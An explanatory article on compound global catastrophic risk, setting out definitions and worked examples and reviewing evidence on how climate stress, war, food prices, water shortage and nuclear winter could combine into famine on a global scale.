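# How much AI adds to compound global catastrophic risk, compared with climate change and war

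## What makes a catastrophic risk compound

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does immense harm to people worldwide. Nuclear war, a severe pandemic and abrupt climate change are the usual examples. Such a risk is compound when several hazards or stresses occur together, or one after another, and make each other's harm worse. A failed harvest, for instance, is deadlier in a country where fighting has closed the roads.

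Researchers have usually studied catastrophic risks one at a time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge considers this a gap, because in a closely connected world a small local shock can set off much larger ones, and slow stresses can wear away a society's ability to cope. Climate stress, armed conflict (including nuclear war) and failing food and water supplies have worried people for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer concern, and people disagree sharply about how much it adds, partly over the facts and partly over what the terms mean.

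### Global catastrophe and human extinction

The most common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) covers events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact", as quoted by the news site ScienceAlert. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) keeps 10% as a rough benchmark for a worldwide loss of life and well-being. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) raises the threshold to 25% of the population and calls a 10% loss "global decimation". Both of its definitions also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, and it acknowledges that the percentages are partly arbitrary.

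The time allowed for the deaths matters as much as their number. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecasting contest that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Possibly nothing in recorded history meets that definition. By the essay's figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades", so both would count at a 10% threshold. The time limit also affects which causes count. A warming climate could kill 10% of humanity over forty years without meeting the five-year definition, while a nuclear war that killed as many would probably do so well within five years. From here on, "global catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years, unless a source uses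 another threshold.

The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, describes it as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The Act does not name AI, but *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the US government under the Act, examines it as one of six threats, alongside climate change and nuclear war. A definition without a number is good enough for a duty to plan ahead, but not for deciding whether a particular famine was large enough to count.

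Extinction is a far higher bar. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. They judge that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with whatever came next. The Act uses "existential risk" to mean only the potential for human extinction, whereas many scholars also include a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because of this inconsistency. An estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction therefore cannot be compared directly with an estimate of the chance that war or hunger kills a tenth of humanity.

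### One drought, two countries

The IPCC (2021), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems. Researchers break risk into parts. The hazard is the harmful event, exposure is who and what the event can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when it does. *Understanding Polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) multiplies these three together, so a flimsy bridge in a place without strong winds runs little risk from wind. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) adds response as a fourth part.

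A hypothetical drought shows how hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine. The drought halves rainfall in two neighbouring countries of 10 million people each, so both face the same hazard. Their exposure differs because 2 million people depend on rain-fed farms in the first country and 8 million in the second. Their vulnerability differs too, because one in ten of those people in the first country has neither savings nor stored grain, compared with one in two in the second. As a result, 200,000 people need help in the first country and 4 million in the second.

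The rest of the difference comes from response capacity, the ability of governments, markets and aid agencies to contain a shock before it spreads. The first government buys grain abroad within weeks and reaches 90% of those in need, which leaves 20,000 people without food. The second is fighting a civil war, its main port is shut, and help reaches only a quarter of the hungry. Three million people go without food, 150 times as many as in the first country, after the same drought. If relief had reached 90% of those in need there too, 400,000 would have gone without.

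The drought was only one cause of the famine. The famine's causes multiply together, so a change in any one of them changes the result, and a cause that doesn't affect the weather can still determine how many people starve.

In practice, a response can itself do harm. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when countries restrict trade after a jump in world food prices, they usually push prices up further. Exposure is also harder to separate from vulnerability at a global scale. Air travel can carry a local outbreak to every continent, so one could describe the flight network as either a weakness of the system or the source of everyone's exposure. Arnscheidt and colleagues count such features as vulnerabilities.

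### Five overlapping terms

Terminology for interacting risks is inconsistent. Simpson and colleagues reviewed three IPCC special reports and found at least a dozen terms for complex risks besides the two defined in the IPCC's glossary. Usage mostly reflected individual authors' preferences. Five terms matter most for the argument over AI.

The term **compound risk** comes from climate science. In the IPCC definition that Simpson and colleagues reproduce, it arises when hazards interact, either in a single extreme event or in several events that coincide or follow one another. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that wrecks the electricity grid shortly before a deadly heatwave. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers have applied the idea well beyond the weather. That broad sense is the useful one here because it includes wars and epidemics as well as storms.

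**Cascading risk** is narrower in that one event has to trigger another. The chain can run one way, or it can loop back and worsen the event that started it. Researchers who study critical infrastructure often use the term, because a power cut can stop the water pumps, and a hospital cannot operate for long without water.

Kemp and colleagues define **systemic risk** as the potential for individual failures to cascade into the failure of the whole system, and they cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a crisis that spread this way. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. World trade is somewhat similar, because it makes up for a poor harvest in one region but also spreads a large enough shortage to every importer.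 Systemic failure usually happens through cascades, so many authors use the two terms almost interchangeably, although most cascades stop long before the system fails.

A **threat multiplier** is a cause that makes other dangers worse, whatever it does directly. The term came into climate policy through the American military. In 2006 the CNA Corporation, a US research organisation, convened a board of eleven retired generals and admirals, who concluded that climate change is a "threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions of the world", according to the Wilson Center. Goodman (2014), the board's founder, dated its first report to 2007 in *The Cost of Inaction*, her testimony to a US Senate committee. By 2014 the board preferred a stronger phrase, "catalyst for conflict", according to Mogelgaard (2014) in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth,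 Natural Resources*. ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, classes both AI and climate change as threat multipliers on its page *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*. It includes AI because AI could heighten nuclear tensions and lower the barriers to biological weapons and to cyberattacks on infrastructure.

**Polycrisis** is the broadest of the five and the most disputed. Mark and colleagues start from the definition used by the Cascade Institute, a research centre, which describes it as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. The United Nations and the World Economic Forum have both adopted the term. Critics say that people tend to see connections between crises that have little to do with each other, and that a crisis often prompts invention and cooperation that also relieve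 other crises. This criticism has some force against loose use of the word, but less against the definition, which requires actual causal links and so would exclude unrelated crises.

### Two test cases

Disasters with unrelated causes can still be compound if one worsens the harm from the other. Suppose an earthquake strikes one continent and an unrelated flood strikes another in the same year. There is no cascade, because neither disaster caused the other. The IPCC uses the word "aggregate" for risks whose independent causes happen to coincide. If separate rescue teams and budgets deal with each disaster, the deaths simply add up. But if both countries rely on the same grain reserve and aid agencies, each gets less help than it would have got alone, and the pair is also compound. ALLFED gives the real example of the locust swarms that were destroying crops in Africa, the Middle East and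 Southeast Asia as COVID-19 spread. Lockdowns and limits on the movement of workers, together with the locusts, increased food stress far more than either might have done alone.

However, small disasters do not become a global one just by coinciding. In the literature that *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* surveys, an existential catastrophe requires one decisive event, several simultaneous events or a single chain of events, rather than many small, unrelated ones.

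If the earthquake causes a tsunami, the result is a cascade. It is also compound if the wave hits people whom the earthquake has already injured or made homeless. It becomes systemic only if the damage spreads through a larger system, for instance because the wave destroys ports on which the world's grain trade depends. A polycrisis would also require crises in food prices, public finances and government in many countries, each making the others worse. A rising sea level would be a "threat multiplier", because it lets every tsunami reach further inland. The term does not describe the earthquake or the tsunami very well.

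The two cases show that whether the first disaster makes the second more likely is a separate question from whether the two do more harm together than they would apart. People easily confuse these questions, but either can be true without the other.

### Why separate risks do not add up

Two shocks coincide more often if one makes the other more likely, even when neither becomes more common overall. In a hypothetical example, drought and war each have a 10% chance of occurring in any given year. If they are independent, both occur in 1% of years (10% of 10%). Now suppose drought makes war more likely, so that war breaks out in 40% of drought years but still in 10% of years overall. Both then occur in 4% of years, four times as often. Over fifty years, the chance that both occur in the same year at least once rises from about 39% to about 87%.

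In a hypothetical case, a drought and a war would each kill 1 million people if they happened alone. Together they would kill 10 million, because the war would use up the food and money that could have limited deaths from the drought.

| How an analyst treats the two shocks | Years with both | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses each alone and adds the results | Not considered | 200,000 |
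| Allows for the extra harm, with independent shocks | 1% | 280,000 |
| Allows for the extra harm, with drought making war likelier | 4% | 520,000 |

Adding up the separate risks misses more than half of the expected deaths in the linked case. It also misses every year in which 10 million people die, and those years matter most in assessing catastrophic risk. If the double shock had killed only 2 million, addition would have given the right average in all three rows, but it still wouldn't have shown how often the deaths fall in the same year.

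Simpson and colleagues point out that interactions can dampen risks as well as amplify them. For example, if governments build up grain stores and settle their disputes over water after a drought, war might follow in only 2% of later drought years, and drought and war would then occur together in one year out of five hundred.

AI could change any number in this example: the chance of each shock, the strength of the link between them, or the death toll when both occur and governments have to respond. Calling AI a main driver of global catastrophe means claiming that at least a quarter of the risk would disappear without it, though a quarter is only a convenient threshold. Calling it a minor accelerant means claiming that it raises the risk by less than that, mostly by worsening existing dangers. If AI is a mitigating factor, the risk would be greater without it.

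## How climate stress, war, hunger and water shortage worsen one another

That example used invented numbers for the drought and the war. Researchers have measured some of the real links well and others badly. The best-known link, from climate to war, is among the most disputed.

In 2025, 266 million people in 47 countries and territories faced high levels of acute food insecurity, according to the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* by the United Nations agriculture and food aid agencies, FAO and WFP. "High levels" means the top three steps of a five-step scale (crisis, emergency and catastrophe). They were 22.9% of the population that analysts examined, compared with 11.3% in 2016. The 2024 total was higher, at almost 296 million, but hunger probably did not fall. Eighteen countries and territories lacked comparable data in 2025, according to WFP USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition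 remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*. Three of them (Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia) together had more than 27 million acutely hungry people in 2024.

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of the latest figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, and deliberate attacks on civilians worldwide, above all in Sudan, killed about 76,500. The total includes those attacks and fights between groups such as drug cartels, although PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes all the deaths as battle-related. Without these two categories, the total is about 153,600.

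A global catastrophe would kill more than 3,000 times as many people as organised violence did in 2025. The evidence on how climate stress, war, hunger and water shortage interact comes from much smaller events, and they could interact differently in a global catastrophe.

### From climate to harvests and water

Heat shortens the period in which grain fills, can sterilise plants in flower, and dries the soil. In *Temperature increase reduces global yields of major crops in four independent estimates*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017) combined two kinds of crop model with statistical studies of past harvests and field-warming experiments. They estimated that each degree Celsius of global warming lowers average yields by 7.4% for maize, 6.0% for wheat, 3.2% for rice and 3.1% for soybeans. These figures exclude adaptation by farmers and the boost that extra carbon dioxide gives some crops.

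Those losses build up over decades, and better seeds and more fertiliser have so far raised yields faster than warming has lowered them. Hunger comes more often from a sharp local loss in a single season. In 2025 Syria had one of its worst droughts in over thirty years, and its wheat and barley harvests were 60% below average, according to FAO and WFP. In Guatemala, dry spells badly damaged the subsistence plots that the poorest farmers rely on for food, but the national maize supply held up because larger farms were little affected. Poor harvests in several major grain regions in the same year, known as a multiple breadbasket failure, would be much harder to make up for.

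Climate change does not cause all the hunger that follows bad weather. The drought of 2023–24 that caused hunger in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe came with El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and cereal harvests recovered in 2025. Climate change can, however, make such a drought worse.

Farming accounts for roughly 70% of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so a drought threatens food and drinking water together. Farmers can pump groundwater to get through a dry year, which saves the harvest but leaves less water for the next drought. Mekonnen and Hoekstra (2016), in *Four billion people facing severe water scarcity*, estimated that about four billion people live with severe scarcity for at least one month a year. Most of them don't go thirsty, because reservoirs, utilities and imported food make up the shortfall, but all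 three depend on money and a working government.

### From climate to war

Bad weather could plausibly lead to war in several ways. A failed harvest leaves people with less to lose by joining a rebellion and can leave a government with less money to prevent one. Drought can push herders onto farmers' land. Heat itself may also make people more aggressive.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, made the best-known attempt to measure the overall effect. They gathered 60 studies of everything from violent crime to civil war and the collapse of ancient states. They excluded studies that only compared hot countries with cool ones, because Nigeria and Norway differ in far more than their weather. Instead, each study had to compare a place with itself at different times. The general model was:

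conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is the place and t is the period. μ captures whatever is permanently different about a place, θ captures changes that affect every place in the same period, and ε is the remaining variation. β is then the effect of unusual weather on conflict. They also rejected results that controlled for income, because heat can lower incomes and holding income fixed would hide part of heat's effect.

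To compare the modern studies, they measured weather in standard deviations, which reflect how much conditions in each place normally vary over time. On average, with more precise studies given more weight, a shift of one standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised conflict between groups by 11.1% and violence between individuals by 2.3%. These are relative increases, so a country with a 5% chance of civil war in a normal year would go to about 5.6%. They still considered the effect large, because they expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050.

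Critics, including the political scientist Halvard Buhaug, objected that many of the studies covered the same African countries and so were not independent. The average also mixed riots, land invasions and civil wars, which may not respond to weather in the same way. The selection rules left out later papers that re-examined the same links and reached different conclusions. The critics reran the analysis for civil conflict alone, including all the main climate variables from each study and the previous period's weather. The median effect fell to 3.5%, and the range of uncertainty included large decreases in conflict.

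The original three authors replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* that the critics had made statistical and coding errors, and that the corrected data supported the first result even under the critics' selection criteria. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) admitted a minor coding error but stood by the objections.

Later research has moved the estimate towards the critics' figure. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2025), Burke, Ferguson and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of conflict between groups and found a median increase of about 5% per standard deviation of temperature, roughly half the earlier figure. Three of the four also wrote the 2013 paper, which makes the downward revision more convincing. The new figure is close to the critics' 3.5%, though it covers more kinds of conflict. The two sides still disagree about whether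 there is a consistent effect. Burke and colleagues found one that was highly statistically significant. They also found that studies covering longer periods tend to show larger effects, which counts against the hope that societies will adapt automatically.

Case studies have a different problem, because researchers have mostly studied countries at war. In the literature on climate and conflict from 1990 to 2017, countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths came up almost three times as often as other countries, after allowing for other differences. Researchers ignored more than half of the twenty countries at the top of two rankings of climate exposure and risk. By looking mainly at wars, they learn little about how often people get through the same weather peacefully. *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* (Hendrix and Poinsatte, 2019) summarises the critics' argument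 that selection bias is so widespread that the literature overstates the link between climate and conflict. According to *The Sophomore Curse*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, Hsiang responded that the critics had not shown how the bias would change any finding. His answer works better for large statistical studies, which usually include many peaceful places and years, than for studies of one or two wars.

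Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle the matter by interviewing eleven leading researchers for six to eight hours each, then bringing them together for two days. The panel included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the fiercest opponents in the debate, according to two other panel members writing on the blog New Security Beat.

The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% if the world warms by about 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and at 26% for about 4°C, assuming that societies stay as developed as they are now. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. Of sixteen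 causes of conflict, the experts ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential. They ranked climate low and were most uncertain about its influence.

The 3–20% range does not measure the effect of human-caused warming, because the definition Mach and colleagues used includes natural droughts. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objected that they were unclear about whether they meant climate or climate change. Some of the risk that climate influenced would also have existed without it. The experts considered only conflict within countries, so their estimates don't cover a war between nuclear powers.

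### The drought before the Syrian war

Syria is probably the most cited example of a climate-related war. The argument is that global warming worsened a drought, the drought drove farmers into the cities, and their arrival helped start the 2011 uprising.

Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) argued in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* that drought contributed to the unrest in Syria. From weather records and climate models, they estimated that human influence on the climate had made a three-year drought as severe as the one in 2007–2010 two to three times as likely. Crops failed across north-eastern Syria, and by their account as many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities that had already taken in large numbers of Iraqi refugees. They also blamed the Syrian government, which had encouraged crops that need a lot of water and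 let farmers deplete the groundwater.

In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017), Selby, Dahi and colleagues disputed all three steps. They found no clear and reliable evidence that human-caused climate change had contributed to the drought. They considered the figure of 1.5 million migrants far too high and preferred estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 families, which would mean a few hundred thousand people. Some of those families had other reasons to leave, since the government had cut fuel subsidies in 2008 and fertiliser subsidies soon afterwards. They also found no solid evidence that the migrants had played a significant part in the early protests.

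Kelley and colleagues replied that they had called the drought a contributing factor, never the sole cause. That is fair, since many politicians and journalists made much stronger claims. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence for the third step, which is the weakest. The drought was severe and some farmers left because of it, but it is unclear whether the uprising would have happened, or turned into a civil war, without them.

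The same drought hit Jordan and Lebanon, where no large-scale violence broke out. Drought alone was therefore not enough to cause a war, but it might still have contributed to the war in Syria, where the government had cut support for farmers when they most needed it.

### From war to hunger and thirst

War causes hunger far more reliably than hunger causes war. Fighting drives farmers off their land, closes roads and markets, and keeps aid workers out. Armies also starve people on purpose. In Sudan, nobody was in the worst category of hunger when war broke out in 2023. By August 2024, parts of the country were in famine, and famine continued through 2025. Analysts also confirmed famine in Gaza in August 2025. According to FAO and WFP, 2025 was the first year with famines in two places since reporting under the current scale began.

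In 2025, 1.4 million people in Haiti, Mali, Gaza, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen faced catastrophic hunger, according to the Cyprus Mail's *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026* (2026). All six places have suffered from war or, in Haiti's case, gang violence. By contrast, a severe drought brought Somalia close to famine in 2022–23, but better rains and sustained aid prevented it.

FAO and WFP sort countries by the main cause of their food crisis:

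| Main cause | Countries and territories, 2025 | Acutely hungry people, 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and insecurity | 19 | 73.9 million | 117.1 million | 147.4 million |
| Weather extremes | 16 | 28.7 million | 56.8 million | 87.5 million |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 10.2 million | 83.9 million | 29.8 million |

The number of hungry people in the conflict row doubled between 2018 and 2025, but the population analysts examined in those countries also grew by 68%. The share who were acutely hungry rose less, from about 19% to about 22%.

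The table also cannot show how much hunger would disappear without war or bad weather, because it assigns each country's entire total to a single cause. Weather was a secondary or lesser cause in another 27 countries. In South Sudan, for example, floods destroyed crops and cut off markets, but the table counts all the country's hungry people under conflict. It counts Afghanistan's under weather, although a major earthquake and the return of many Afghans from abroad also contributed to the crisis there.

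Armies attack water supplies as well as food. The Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California, keeps a list of violent incidents in which water was a trigger, a weapon or a target. It counted about 420 for 2024, up from about 235 in 2022. The rise doesn't prove that more people are fighting over scarce water, because in many of these incidents armed groups bombed pipelines and treatment plants in wars that had begun for other reasons. Better news coverage can also raise the count. These attacks worsen hunger. When the pumps stop, irrigated fields dry out and people drink dirty water. Children who get diarrhoea from it absorb less from their food.

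### How export bans turn shortages into price spikes

Wars and droughts can also cause hunger in distant countries by raising the price of food. Even a small loss can raise prices sharply, because countries export only a small part of most harvests. Suppose the world grows 100 million tonnes of a grain and exports 10 million, and then a poor season destroys 2 million tonnes, or 2% of the harvest. If the exporting countries keep enough at home to protect their own people, the whole loss falls on trade, which shrinks by a fifth. Large stocks could fill the gap, but if stocks are low, importers have to outbid one another for the remaining grain.

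In 2007–08 the world price of rice roughly tripled within about six months, although there was no global shortage of rice. Wheat and maize had become expensive after droughts, rising oil prices and growing demand for biofuels, and stocks were low. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to keep prices down at home, and importers such as the Philippines responded by buying heavily. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused 45% of the rise in the world price of rice from 2006 to 2008 and almost 30% of the rise for wheat. Fear of a shortage had caused much of the crisis, and the price of rice fell in mid-2008 after news that Japan might release some of its stockpile, before any of it was shipped.

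The next major crisis began in February 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine closed Ukraine's main ports. The two countries had together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and world food prices reached a record in March. A heatwave then damaged India's wheat crop, and in May the Indian government banned most wheat exports, which raised prices further. The invasion and the heatwave were unrelated, but both reduced the amount of wheat available for export.

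World food prices fell in the second half of 2022, partly because a deal brokered by the United Nations and Turkey let grain ships leave Ukraine. Many poor countries benefited little. According to FAO and WFP, they lacked the foreign currency to import more food and the money to help people pay for it, so their already high food prices kept rising until 2024. In countries where economic shocks were the main cause of hunger, the number of acutely hungry people rose from 30.2 million in 2021 to 83.9 million in 2022. FAO and WFP count the effects of the war in Ukraine as economic shocks, so the conflict row of the table understates the hunger that war causes.

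In March 2026, FAO and WFP warned that fighting in the Middle East was disrupting trade routes and driving up food and fuel prices, although they considered it too early for a full assessment. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, interrupted supplies of energy and fertiliser, according to Particle.news' *Global Hunger Report Finds 266 Million in Crisis*. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and the Gulf exports large amounts of both. A fertiliser shortage reduces food supplies mainly at the next harvest, months after the fighting. However, the world was better supplied with food than in 2007, and food prices had been broadly stable during 2025, though still about 24% above their level before COVID-19.

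### From food prices to unrest and weaker governments

High food prices can cause unrest. Bellemare (2015), in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, compared monthly world food prices with news reports of food-related unrest from 1990 to 2011. Because unrest can also raise prices, he used natural disasters to isolate price rises unrelated to politics. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but price volatility did not.

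Politics then determines how far the unrest goes. In April 2008 the Haitian senate dismissed the prime minister after a week of food riots, while many other governments calmed protests with subsidies or price controls. Few food riots have turned into wars, so although the evidence that high prices cause protests is fairly good, it does not show that they cause civil wars.

War weakens governments more directly. A typical civil war shrinks a country's economy by 15%, according to figures cited in Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's *Climate change and conflict*. It also causes 500,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. When the economy shrinks, the government collects less tax and has less to spend on clinics, wells and food for the hungry.

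The damage also crosses borders. South Sudan's economy shrank by 23.8% in 2025 after a long disruption to its oil revenues. Meanwhile, the war in neighbouring Sudan pushed up food prices, so people needed more help just as their government had less to give. Foreign aid could have made up some of the difference, but funding for food aid and farming in countries with food crises had fallen back to its 2016–17 level.

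Mach's panel ranks weak states and recent violence among the main causes of war, so the process can reinforce itself. Ferguson, Burke and colleagues argue in *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* that warming could trap African countries in a cycle of conflict and low growth, and they report evidence that such a trap is emerging. It is harder to establish how much warming contributes to it, because poor countries with recent wars would face a high risk of further war in any climate.

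### How strong the links are

War's effect on hunger is the strongest of these links. The effect is large, its mechanism is visible, and in Sudan famine followed the start of the war within about sixteen months. It is also well established that heat and drought reduce harvests, though local losses vary greatly. Export bans clearly raise world food prices, but their effect on hunger depends on whether importing countries can pay. The link from food prices to protest is moderately strong. The link from climate to war is weaker and much less certain, and the evidence that drought caused the Syrian war is weaker still.

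Poverty and bad government affect the whole ranking in two ways. They cause both hunger and war, so the two would often occur in the same countries even if neither caused the other. Hsiang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each place with itself at different times. But poverty also determines how much harm a given shock does, and that comparison cannot remove this effect. For *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (2024), Burke, Ferguson and colleagues divided Africa into small areas and followed them from 1989 to 2019. Hot weather raised the risk of conflict much less in countries with a higher national income. Burke and colleagues suspect this is mainly because richer states are better able to protect people and keep order.

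Public programmes can weaken the link between climate stress and violence even where people remain poor. In studies that Burke and colleagues reviewed in 2025, the effect of heat on murders in Mexico fell after the government expanded cash payments to poor families. A public jobs scheme in India weakened the link between poor monsoon rains and conflict. In Indonesia, low rainfall triggered conflict except where local irrigation was good.

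If AI changes how often wars happen or how well governments work, it could therefore affect hunger more than by slightly raising or lowering global temperatures. But good government may reduce climate-related risk less as the world warms. Mach's panel estimated a 67% chance that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related risk seen so far, and a 57% chance that it could do so in a world about 4°C warmer.

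## How these links could lead to a global catastrophe

The crises of recent years were far too small to count as global catastrophes. Even if all 266 million people who faced acute hunger in 2025 had died, the toll would have been about a third of the threshold, which is 10% of the world's population. China's famine of 1959–61, probably the deadliest in history, killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1% of the world's population at the time. For hunger to kill 10% within a few years, it would have to strike much of the world at once and last longer than the world's food reserves.

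Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a theory of "synchronous failure" that explains how crises could grow so large. A stress can build up for years and then release suddenly, several stresses can strike together, and one failure can set off others. According to the theory, all three become more likely as human activity grows, connections multiply and variety shrinks. Food supply fits this description quite well, since a few regions export a few kinds of grain to most of the world. Bad weather in several of those regions, or a nuclear war, could suddenly cut the supply.

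### Bad harvests in several regions at once

A breadbasket is a region that grows much of the world's grain, such as the American Midwest. Poor harvests in one breadbasket are common, and good harvests elsewhere usually make up for them. A multiple breadbasket failure is more likely if the same weather pattern affects several regions. The jet stream, a band of strong wind high above the middle latitudes, moves in large waves that link weather in distant places. When the waves stall, they can hold hot, dry air over parts of North America, Europe and Asia at once. Climate change might make such joint heatwaves more likely, according to research described in ClimateChangePost's *risk of food production failures in different global breadbaskets*.

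*Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compared weather extremes with harvests in the main growing regions. It found that the risk of simultaneous failure had risen for wheat, maize and soybeans but fallen for rice, mostly because changes in sunlight had favoured rice. Heat explained more of the increase than rainfall did, but the study found no clear link with climate change, according to ClimateChangePost.

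A second paper by Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure* (2019), used a climate model to project future risks. It described how extremes in five regions move together using a copula, a statistical tool that separates the chance of a bad season in each place from the tendency of bad seasons to coincide. For maize, the risk of multiple failure was 6% in the historical climate (0.85°C above pre-industrial levels), 40% at 1.5°C and 54% at 2°C, so most of the increase came before 1.5°C. The relative increase in risk between 1.5°C and 2°C was 35% for maize, 40% for wheat and 23% for soybeans.

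The world is already close to the first of those warmer climates. In 2024 the average temperature was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, although one year does not establish a long-term average. Yet food was well supplied in 2025 and prices were broadly stable. Either the model overstates the risk, or many of the failures it counts are poor seasons that reserves and other regions can absorb. However, a later study in *Nature Communications*, summarised in Scimex's *Climate change may increase the likelihood of simultaneous crop failures worldwide*, found that current climate models underestimate the risk of low yields in several regions at once.

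The world stores enough food for about nine months, according to a figure cited by Jehn (2026) in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. That is much more than weather has ever destroyed. If world food production fell by a tenth, the yearly shortfall would equal a little over a month of consumption, and the stores could in principle cover it for seven years. In practice, some of that food is always in transit or in shops, and governments with large reserves may refuse to sell them.

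How much the reserves help depends on trade. *Climate change threatens global breadbaskets*, from the Austrian research institute IIASA, gives one example of trade easing a shortage and one of trade spreading it. If heavy rain ruins soybeans in India, imports from Argentina can replace them. But if heat in Australia reduces wheat exports to the European Union, a drought in Europe becomes harder to manage. Export bans, like those of 2007–08 and 2022, can then concentrate a shortage that the world could have shared, causing hunger in the countries that import the most food.

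For bad weather alone to kill a tenth of humanity, harvest losses would probably have to be several times larger than any on record, or last for years while trade broke down. Researchers have good evidence that simultaneous poor harvests happen, but little evidence that weather could cause losses on that scale.

### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear war could cause much larger losses. The explosions would set cities on fire, and soot from the fires would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight. Crops would then fail in countries that no bomb had hit.

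The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, describes the early steps. Heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, while the blast breaks up buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, the fires merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift the soot higher. Scientists saw smoke rise this way after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, although those fires produced hundreds of times less soot than even a small nuclear war might.

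The most widely cited estimate of how a nuclear war would affect food production is by Xia and colleagues (2022). They simulated six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, in a climate model, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and calorie production from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years. That would be a larger loss than any since worldwide records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age than it is now. Calorie production from the main crops fell by about 90% three to four years after the war.

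They then calculated how many people each country could feed by the end of the year after the war. Four of the six cases are:

| War | Soot, million tonnes | Killed by the bombs | People without food | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
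| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 larger weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The small weapons each have an explosive power of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb, and the larger ones 100 kilotons. The shares are fractions of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries studied in 2010. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes the usual summary that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan. That figure applies only to the larger versions of the war, and the smallest would not reach the threshold for a global catastrophe.

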